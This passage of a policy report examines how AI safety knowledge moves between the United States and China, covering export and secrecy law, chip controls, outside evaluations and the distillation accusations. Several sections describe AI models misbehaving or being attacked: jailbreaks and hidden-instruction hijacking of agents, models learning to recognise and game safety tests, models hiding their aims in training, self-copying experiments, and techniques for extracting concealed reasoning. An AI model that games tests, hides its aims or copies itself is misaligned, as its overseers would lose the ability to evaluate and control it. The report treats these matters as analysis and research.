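Visa restrictions can prevent people from meeting in person. In 2020 President Trump suspended entry for many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for military ends. The restriction is based on a person's affiliations and has no exemption for people who work on AI safety.

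A flat ban would look more like the Wolf Amendment, which Congress first passed in 2011 and has repeatedly renewed. It bars NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically authorises the work or NASA certifies that it poses no risk of transferring sensitive technology. The amendment also covers the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which helps to shape AI policy. In 2011, Congress's auditors found that the office had broken the ban by hosting Chinese officials, but Justice Department lawyers maintained that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy in this way.

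A rule like this is easier to follow than the EAR, because an official does not have to classify each piece of know-how. But it blocks harmless work along with dangerous work, and people still misread it. In 2013 NASA barred Chinese scientists from a conference on planets outside the solar system. Other astronomers threatened a boycott, and Frank Wolf, the congressman behind the amendment, objected that it did not apply to such multilateral meetings. NASA let the Chinese scientists apply again. An AI version would need an explicit exemption for safety work, and even then cautious officials might refuse to approve it.

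### What China allows its researchers to share

China controls technology exports through a catalogue. Companies may not export "prohibited" technologies and need a licence for "restricted" ones. In 2020 the government added technology for personalised recommendations to the catalogue, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok.

On 16 October 2026, Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Under the draft, the prohibited list would include core technologies of large models trained on the state's most sensitive data and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government functions, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, give further details:

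- Using AI to generate and mutate malicious code would be a prohibited technology. Using AI to help find software vulnerabilities would be a restricted one.
- Technologies already in the public domain, through open-source releases or academic papers, would be exempt.
- Companies would get automatic licences to release AI technology as open source, do joint research with foreign resources or help to set international standards.
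- Letting foreigners use a restricted model through an app or programming interface would not count as exporting it. Installing the model on servers abroad would.

These exemptions would allow plenty of safety cooperation. The draft is clearer than US law about online access to models but stricter about first publication. A US laboratory can normally release its code without permission, while a Chinese laboratory would have to apply for a licence to release a restricted technology, even if approval were automatic. A test for hacking skills could fall under the entry on malicious code or the one on vulnerabilities.

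As of 29 October, most of this was still a proposal, but a requirement to register some transfers in advance had applied since 16 October, as EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports. The ministries had been considering such controls for months. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a hawkish Washington think tank, relays a July Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss simple licences for weaker models and close monitoring of stronger ones, open-source models included. The draft that followed was more lenient on open source than those talks suggested. It came out while the two governments were making progress in AI safety talks, as PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes.

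Secrecy law is less predictable. China requires a security review before anyone sends "important data" abroad, and in 2023 it extended its counter-espionage law to any documents or data that bear on national security. A Chinese engineer who wants to show an American colleague a record of how a model failed a test may struggle to tell whether these rules cover it.

People who handle state secrets also need permission to leave the country. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Chinese authorities have also been investigating whether Manus, an AI start-up with links to Meta, broke export law when it tried to leave China. Such cases give researchers good reason to ask permission before giving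 a foreigner detailed advice, even about safety.

### How much of the chill comes from caution?

Caution seems to limit the sharing of published methods by academic researchers more than the law does. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University who handled communications for NeurIPS in 2025, told The Wire China that colleagues worry about whether they "should even give a talk at Chinese universities". US export law doesn't forbid such a talk if it covers public research. A professor at another American university, whose research is all in the public domain, is still very careful about contact with Chinese scientists and said that everyone "tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side". These are the impressions of a few people, but the mistake by NeurIPS and the advice from the University of South Florida are consistent with them.

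There are reasons for this caution. A deliberate breach of the EAR can bring up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can fine people even for accidental violations. Researchers also remember the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022 and ended up targeting mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. Turning down an invitation to Beijing carries no legal risk. The rules can also change suddenly, as Anthropic discovered in June. A university lawyer may advise against a joint project with DeepSeek that is legal today because the company could be added to the Entity List at any time.

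For private work with Zhipu or BAAI, the main obstacle is the law itself, which better legal advice would not remove. Company engineers face a third barrier, because their employers' secrecy rules would stop most of them from sharing a training recipe with anyone outside the company, even in their own country.

BIS could reduce researchers' needless caution by publishing worked examples of how export rules apply to AI safety work. Researchers can already ask it for an advisory opinion on a specific plan, but each answer mainly helps the person who asked. American guidance would not change travel limits or secrecy in China, so a Chinese researcher might still stay silent on a call that both countries' export rules allow.

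## How much safety knowledge crosses the border already?

A good deal of safety knowledge already passes between the two countries, mostly in the open. Papers, written principles and released code reach engineers in both countries on the day they appear. Training data, unreleased models and practical advice mostly stay inside the companies that own them. US companies and intelligence agencies accuse Chinese developers of covertly copying American models on a huge scale. It is much less clear whether the copying transferred any safety along with abilities.

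### Papers with authors in both countries

US and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other pair of countries, Bucknall and colleagues report. In AI safety, American authors' foreign co-authors have most often been based in China since 2017, when it overtook Britain. But most American safety papers have no foreign author.

These counts stop at 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, because the data for 2023 and 2024 were incomplete. They therefore cannot show how scientists reacted to the export controls that began in October 2022, or to the tensions that surfaced at NeurIPS. They are also a crude measure of what people learn from each other, since a paper counts the same whether its authors worked together for a year or exchanged a few emails.

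Working side by side matters because it passes on tacit knowledge. The best-known example in AI is Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in 1998. In 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, a design that developers around the world adopted. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such laboratory in China.

Know-how also moves with people. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) cites an estimate that about 38% of top AI researchers in the United States took their first degree in China. Mahmood, who writes for the America First Policy Institute, sees these researchers mainly as an espionage risk. An engineer who moves back to China takes along a good sense of what works in alignment, which co-authorship counts would not record.

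### What US laboratories publish

US laboratories share ideas much more freely than materials. OpenAI and Anthropic have published long documents on how their models should behave and waived copyright in them, so a Chinese developer may copy the text. Anthropic has published experiments in which models hid their aims during training. In October 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that checks text against a safety policy.

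In 2022 Anthropic also released raw data, with well over 100,000 human comparisons of model answers and records of people trying to provoke harmful ones. Researchers at Peking University used many prompts from those records to build BeaverTails, a collection of about 330,000 questions and answers labelled for safety. They then published it for anyone to use, including American developers.

Laboratories seldom release such data from their best current models. They have also become protective of the reasoning that models write before answering. OpenAI has hidden the raw version since it introduced o1 in September 2024, partly, it said, to protect its competitive advantage. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Hiding the full text also hinders safety research, because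 outside researchers would need it to study how well monitoring works.

### Alignment research in China

Chinese researchers also contribute their own methods. The Peking University group behind BeaverTails developed Safe RLHF, a variant of training on human preferences, and published the method and code. Ordinary RLHF gives each answer a single score, so a very helpful answer can score well despite some harm. Safe RLHF trains one model to score helpfulness, R, and another to score harm, C. It then trains the language model to maximise R − λC, raising the weight λ whenever average harm exceeds a set limit.

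Companies publish safety work as well. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers, in September 2025, and outsiders know that DeepSeek used Anthropic's constitutional AI only because DeepSeek described it in a technical report. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework for managing frontier risks. It sets "red lines" that developers should not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning, much as American laboratories' policies do.

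Chinese developers disclose less about how well their safeguards work. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Zhipu, signed safety commitments in December 2024. But when Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported no results for safeguards, hacking ability or resistance to hijacking, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

### How Chinese models do on outside tests

CAISI could fill that gap without Zhipu's help, because the weights were public. It downloaded them, ran the model on its own servers and found a mixed picture:

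| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most, even when testers used public jailbreaks |
| 10 tasks of building a working exploit, without openly malicious wording | Never refused |
| Sensitive questions about biology | Answered more often than US models, less often than other Chinese models |
| Publicly known hijacking attacks | None succeeded |
| Hijacking attacks that a program kept refining | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed US models |

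(In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read.)

The first two results suggest that the model has learned to refuse requests that sound malicious more than requests that are dangerous. The comparison with US models is somewhat unfair to Zhipu, because the US models ran with their companies' extra filters on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any that Zhipu may add to its own service. But anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 also gets it without those filters.

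Other Chinese models did worse. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of attempts. In July the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. In one of ten tries, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

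There are signs of progress on hijacking. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to it than US models, and a year later no public attack worked on GLM-5.2. One explanation is that developers can train against public attacks, whereas expert biology tests stay secret. But this is only a guess, because the comparison is between two models from different companies.

Alignment problems have spread too. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went in a few months from almost never noticing a test to noticing tests nearly as well as US models do. The models include Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). Laboratories in both countries therefore need tests that a model cannot recognise, and neither country has a finished method to sell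 or withhold.

CAISI's reports already share safety knowledge with Chinese developers. Zhipu can read for free that its model refuses crude requests but helps with well-phrased ones. CAISI keeps its test questions on hijacking, hacking and biology private, so Zhipu learns where its model fails without seeing the test. Developers may not act on such reports. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 the following month, and simple tricks still got past its safeguards, though a month is a short time to retrain a model.

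Americans have a direct interest in how much safety knowledge crosses the border. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, often in ways that are hard to track.

### Meetings and joint reports

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought senior Chinese and Western scientists together since October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on five red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, or deceive its developers.

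The statement set a limit that researchers could test, though it included no tests itself. Nine months later, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had made working copies of themselves: Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. The team had given the models suitable tools and told them to copy themselves, so the experiment measured whether they could do it, not whether they would do it without being told. The models were also copying files on a computer that the researchers controlled, which is much easier than escaping from a guarded one. Still, a Chinese team had tested an American model against a jointly agreed limit and published the result without needing permission from either government.

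The Singapore Consensus started with a meeting of about 100 researchers in April 2025. It sorts safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks and controlling them in use, and it looks for topics on which competitors would benefit from working together. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, summarises the published evidence, with advice from a panel that includes a Chinese nominee. Both documents give the two countries a shared vocabulary and list of open problems. They draw on public research, so neither contains methods that a laboratory had kept secret.

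Smaller visits produce even less written material. Three American policy specialists spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing in April 2026 discussing loss of control over AI. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren 2026) describes how they presented a method, borrowed from intelligence work, for spotting early warnings of loss of control, along with ideas for monitoring AI systems in layers. They returned convinced that there was a basis for structured talks, but they had gone to argue for such talks, so their judgment is not neutral. The contacts they made could still be useful in an emergency.

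In the terms used by Bucknall and colleagues, nearly all of this is coordination and very little of it is collaboration. (Two of them worked for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues, when they wrote the paper.)

### Who may use American models

A Chinese researcher who wants to test a leading American model usually cannot get legitimate access. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024. Anthropic did not serve China either, and in September 2025 it extended its ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned by firms from China or another unsupported country. The ban applies to a Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary, for example, regardless of how it plans to use the model.

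The companies chose these bans, which go further than export law requires. Chinese researchers cannot query Claude from Beijing without breaking Anthropic's terms, while Americans may download most of the best Chinese models, examine their inner workings and publish what they find.

### The distillation accusations

Chinese developers have got around the bans on an enormous scale, if Anthropic is right. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three of them of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data. In September the company accused seven. An "exchange" here is one request and its reply:

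| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |
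| SenseTime | Not named | No count; it bought transcripts from data vendors |

The September figures cover different periods, so they are not a fair way to rank the companies. The count for Alibaba had also grown a great deal since June, when Anthropic complained to US senators of about 28 million exchanges (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*).

The main target was Claude's reasoning. According to Anthropic, Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, making Claude write out its full reasoning before answering. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the coded reference that Claude's interface returned in place of the raw reasoning, then opened a new session and got Claude to turn the reference back into text.

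Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own, including almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot in one ten-day period. This could spoil safety tests, because a tester who used Moonshot's service to check how Kimi behaves might have been testing Claude. That is a good reason to download the weights, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

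The US government has sided with the companies. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese developers, five of them also on Anthropic's list, and said the Chinese government was probably aware (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The targets included versions of GPT, Gemini and Grok as well as Claude (Caixin Global, *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds*, 2026). Later that month OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

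China's Commerce Ministry called the distillation allegations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including American ones, and threatened to retaliate if Washington acts against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In June, Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime, accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

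The ministry is right about the technique, as Anthropic acknowledges, but that does not address the complaint about false identities and stolen payment cards. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot check the account records it relies on. However, several US developers have reported similar attacks, so the accusations are unlikely to be entirely invented.

It is less certain how much Chinese developers gained. The US agencies, quoted by CyberScoop, called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the developers' strategy. Mahmood finds support for this in the steady lag of a few months between the best American and Chinese models, which would fit a regular cycle of release and copying. But Chinese laboratories that read American papers and reproduced the results with fewer chips would also lag by a fairly steady interval. Counting exchanges shows how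 hard a developer tried to copy Claude, but not how good the developer's model would have been without copying.

### Does safety survive the copying?

Anthropic wrote in February that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards. By September it said without qualification that they do not transfer. It published no measurements of a distilled model's refusals with either statement, and it has an interest in presenting copied models as dangerous. But there are good technical reasons to think it is mostly right.

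Some of Claude's safeguards are separate programs that screen for dangerous requests, and nobody can copy those by collecting Claude's answers. Other safeguards are trained into the model itself, and a student model can learn these only if they show up in its training data. The campaigns mostly collected answers on coding, data analysis and multi-step tasks, in which Claude would rarely have needed to refuse. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that further training can weaken a model's existing refusals even when the new data are harmless.

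Subtler traits seem unlikely to transfer between Claude and Qwen either, because their base models are neither the same nor closely matched. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a student model can pick up its teacher's preferences even from lists of numbers, but they saw this only when both started from the same or a closely matched base model.

Some alignment probably transfers this way. A developer that trains on Claude's answers is repeating the first step of OpenAI's 2022 recipe, with Claude instead of contractors writing the example answers. Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be more than eleven times the 13,000 or so examples that OpenAI used. Claude's habits of following instructions closely or admitting uncertainty could easily carry over to the new model. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek also used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against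 written criteria.

The recipient decides how to use safety knowledge that crosses the border. DeepSeek asked Claude for inoffensive ways to handle questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. In an April memo, the White House complained that distillation can remove guardrails that keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Claude, an American model, may have helped DeepSeek build the guardrails that replaced the American ones.

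The safeguards on one model may limit what another model learns from its answers. Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but poorly at hacking. In 41 exploit tasks it never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a possible explanation, which is that Moonshot trained it largely on Claude's answers, from which Anthropic's filters had removed advanced hacking. If so, Claude's safeguards made Kimi K3 less skilled at hacking but no more reluctant to try, since it still attempted the attacks. Moonshot may simply have spent less effort on hacking. But Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from the well-guarded Fable and turned to models whose safeguards it judged weaker.

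Zhipu is among the companies accused of distilling Claude, yet its model GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests. Those refusals could come from Zhipu's own training, from published methods or from Claude. A laboratory could test whether distillation passes on refusals by training two copies of one base model, one on Claude's answers and the other on equally good human answers, and comparing what each refuses. Anthropic says it has studied how distillation passes on dangerous abilities, so it could presumably run this test too.

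### What a Chinese laboratory still lacks

A Chinese laboratory that wants to align a model can already read the main methods, download classifiers from OpenAI and Alibaba, and study the faults CAISI found in its competitors' products. Withholding the next general alignment paper would probably make little difference to it. It cannot get the filters that guard American models, the private test questions, records of training runs that went wrong, or advice from someone who has fixed the same fault before. Distillation does not supply these either, since it mainly transfers skills, which are what Washington most wants to keep from China.

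## Do chip controls help or hinder cooperation on safety?

Chinese laboratories are also short of chips, because the US government restricts which ones they can buy or rent. Supporters of these controls think an American lead makes talks on safety possible and lets American developers be more careful. Critics think the controls damage the talks and make it harder for Chinese developers to be careful.

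### The case for controls

In May 2026, while President Trump was meeting President Xi in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead" (CNBC, *China Economy*, 2026). He doubted that the same discussions would be happening if China were as far ahead as the US was.

In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that denying China chips gives democracies a buffer of time to build powerful AI more carefully. Without that buffer, a laboratory that stops for three months to investigate a worrying test result may fall behind a rival that does not. Amodei had written a year earlier that strict controls could, at least for a while, leave only the United States and its allies with the most powerful systems.

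Chip controls should also reduce danger if they leave fewer teams racing to build advanced AI. In the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, if the teams are bitter rivals and know nothing about anyone's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Finally, Washington could offer to lift the controls in return for cooperation on safety.

### The case against

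Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, and Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, argued in *MIT Technology Review* in January 2025 that an AI arms race would have no winners and that the two countries should work together instead. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called the controls a failure because they push China to develop its own chips. (Huang wants to sell chips to China, just as Amodei competes with Chinese developers.)

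Critics make four claims about safety:

- Chinese officials will take American talk of AI safety as a cover for containment. Anthropic, for instance, warns loudly about the dangers of AI and also lobbies for tighter chip controls.
- China will move to home-made chips, which outsiders find harder to track.
- Chinese laboratories will have less computing power for safety work.
- Both sides will feel that they have less time.

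Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that chip controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but might speed up China's chip industry later. He wanted to keep the controls and also develop common safety protocols with China.

### How far have controls slowed China?

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July that China trailed the United States by six to 18 months, mainly because it lacked computing power, not talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). Most outside estimates are shorter, at about three to eight months. After the November rule on rented chips, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months.

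These figures measure how far behind China is, but the controls are only one cause of that gap, and money is another. Chan notes that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chinese laboratories would probably have trailed even without the controls.

Some restricted chips also reach China despite the controls. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up there. If an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that is equivalent to about a million H100s. Part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. Taiwan records the country to which it ships a server, while China records the country that made it, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia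 counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The value of the servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some of these are ordinary servers that need no licence, but Nanos and colleagues argue that the average price is too high for this to be true of most of them. They sell data on this market, and much of their evidence is private.

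The November rule could have a larger effect, because rented data centres abroad supply roughly 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that this rented capacity would grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later (cited in Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). Losing the full 30% would set Chinese companies back about six months if their total computing power doubles every year, or about four months if it triples. The actual loss should be smaller, since BIS may grant licences and companies can still rent below the threshold. But a laboratory that needs many linked chips for one big training run could be set back more than the average company.

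Chinese companies say that the shortage is real. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the next generations of its Hunyuan model could take longer. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. A day later, Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its target for data centres. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that DeepSeek cut off long conversations and capped daily use for non-paying users. Executives have a reason to blame delays on others, but they also dislike giving investors bad news, so they are probably not exaggerating much.

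An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax were the most vulnerable, because they might have to rent computing power from their rivals Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. The rule could therefore reduce the number of Chinese developers near the frontier, as supporters hope, but it does not reduce the number of American developers, which are further ahead.

### Did new controls stop the talks?

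Beijing has broken off talks on dangerous subjects before to show its anger. It suspended talks on climate change and several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over US arms sales to the island. If chip controls had the same effect on AI talks, these should have stopped after each major tightening. They mostly did not:

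| New US control | What followed |
|---|---|
| October 2023: the H800 and similar chips | A month later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. |
| December 2024: a wider range of chips and chipmaking tools | China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. There were few signs of official AI talks until 2026, but the US administration had also changed. |
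| May 2026: chips for Chinese companies' units abroad | The two governments held the first session of their new AI dialogue in September and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. |
| November 2026: chips for data centres that rent to Chinese companies | The presidents met on the day the rule took effect, and China announced more cooperation on AI. |

The controls intruded on the Biden-era talks. When officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese delegation protested against US restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides never announced a second round.

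The November case is the most useful because the rule and the summit came so close together. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the new dialogue would "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release. Six days later, the Commerce Department announced a rule that Bessent's department had helped write.

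On 17 November, the Chinese foreign ministry said that US chip export restrictions disrupt global supply chains (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of departing from what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures, but also asked for consultation (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). State media reported no threat to the AI talks in either statement. Two days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI (China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026)).

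On 24 November, China extended its suspension of the minerals ban it imposed in 2024 in response to earlier chip controls. In The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the trade truce, but that it "retains a re-escalation switch". A researcher at the Commerce Ministry said that China was being patient because different US agencies had "different practices". That seems fair, given that Bessent had challenged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the Situation Room earlier in the month, according to a CNN report cited in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

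Beijing therefore had reasons to wait, but they may not last. Xi also wants calm relations before a leadership congress in 2027. The AI talks are tied to trade, since their first session took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it collapses, the AI talks could end too, even if neither government objects to them.

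New controls have not stopped governments from talking so far. It is much harder to tell whether Chinese officials and engineers say less in those talks because of the controls, since nobody can observe what they would have said otherwise. It is just as hard to tell whether a government suspects that safety is a cover for containment, since a government with that suspicion might still attend the meetings to see what it could learn.

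### Does the lead bring Beijing to the table?

*‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards for AI at the White House in September. Trump was unwilling to go further, arguing that extra safeguards could cost the United States its lead.

This partly supports Bessent's argument. A country that is behind has a good reason to want limits on the most advanced systems, but the country that is ahead has a reason to refuse them, so a lead may make talks easier to start but harder to conclude. The resulting dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

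The idea that Washington could trade looser chip controls for safety commitments is mostly untested. In May, Reuters reported that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 while the delegations in Beijing were discussing guardrails. Bessent said he knew nothing about the approvals (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). By September, the two governments had signed nothing on guardrails and the licensed chips were not shipping (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In November, Beijing was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If Beijing is willing to turn away H200s, Washington would probably have to offer something better to get a promise on safety.

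MacCarthy suggests another way restrictions could encourage talks. Bans on each other's models would be costly for both countries, so a dialogue on safety offers them an "off-ramp". Talks have begun since MacCarthy wrote this in July, but there have also been more bans. In October, Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, according to China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

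### Has anyone spent a lead on safety?

Companies have sometimes used a lead over rivals to delay a release. OpenAI said it spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, when no rival had a comparable model on sale. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to selected partners at first, because of its hacking abilities. But a company that delays a release can keep training the next model, so these decisions did not necessarily slow development.

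The US government has not used the lead to slow development either. It did hold up Fable and Mythos for 18 days in June, but because it feared that foreign militaries would use them. Later that month Bessent said that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead (Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*), and an official who believes this will see any slowdown as a loss.

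Even if chip controls keep the United States ahead of China, an American laboratory that pauses development to work on safety could fall behind its domestic rivals. Suppose the best American laboratory is six months ahead of China but only one month ahead of its nearest American rival. If it pauses for three months, the United States is still ahead, but the laboratory is now second. To avoid this, it would need an agreement or a law that made its American rivals pause too, which chip controls do not provide.

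The lead is also short. Six months of extra testing, as with GPT-4, would be twice as long as a three-month lead and would use up most of an eight-month one.

A company with plenty of computing power may still devote little of it to safety. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received close to that share.

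An American lead in AI still has some value. After a frightening accident, Washington might order every American laboratory to stop, and it could do so more easily if China were six months behind than if the two countries were level. Past behaviour does not reliably predict whether Washington would give that order.

### Do chip shortages weaken Chinese safety work?

Basic alignment training needs little computing power. DeepSeek reported that all post-training took about 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours used to train its V3 model, or roughly 0.2%. That would take less than seven hours on the 758 H100s that a data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence. A chip shortage is therefore a poor explanation for a model's vulnerability to simple jailbreaks.

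But V3 dates from 2024, and some newer safety work needs more computing power. Testing an AI agent may mean running it repeatedly for hours at a time. Filters that read every request and answer use computing power for as long as the service runs, and a company that already limits free users' access may not want to run them. Chinese laboratories do not publish how much computing power they use for safety, so outsiders cannot tell whether that amount has fallen.

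### Chinese chips

China is moving to domestic chips. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, according to Chan. By 2025, Chinese companies had 41%, and Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its latest Ascend chips in 2026. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) think the newest curbs add to Beijing's incentive to speed up the move.

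Looser controls probably would not reverse China's move to domestic chips. China set out to lead the world in chips in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls on AI chips, and Beijing has pressed companies to buy Chinese chips even when Washington was willing to license Nvidia's. The controls seem to have sped up a policy that already existed.

Critics are right that Washington can see less of Huawei's business than of Nvidia's. It can demand Nvidia's sales records, as it did in the Megaspeed investigation. But the trade figures collected by Nanos and colleagues suggest that it had already lost track of many Nvidia chips. Advanced Chinese chips might be easier to count in one respect, because only a few factories can make them. The largest, SMIC, was running at 98% of its capacity in November. Inspectors would still need China's permission to visit the factories.

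### Do controls make either side hurry?

If Chan is right that the controls slow China now but strengthen its chip industry later, the US lead will shrink over time. Americans who believe this have a reason to push ahead while the lead lasts. Expecting tighter rules also encourages Chinese companies to acquire computing power early. Reuters reported that they were scrambling for capacity abroad even before the November rule.

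A rush to acquire chips does not prove that anyone is taking more risks with AI models. Studies of technology races reach different conclusions about whether a rival that falls behind becomes more careful or more reckless.

The effect of chip controls on cooperation depends largely on what Beijing wants from AI. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence and care more about spreading AI through factories, hospitals and public services. If so, they are not racing to build it before their chips run out. But Chan also said that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building general intelligence, and outsiders have little way of knowing whether China's leaders now share that goal.

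## What happened when nuclear rivals shared safety technology?

From the 1960s to the 2000s, American officials debated whether to help rivals prevent accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonations by sharing safety devices. The United States helped Moscow twice but turned down China and Pakistan. RAND draws on these decisions in its advice about AI and China.

### Locks and sensors

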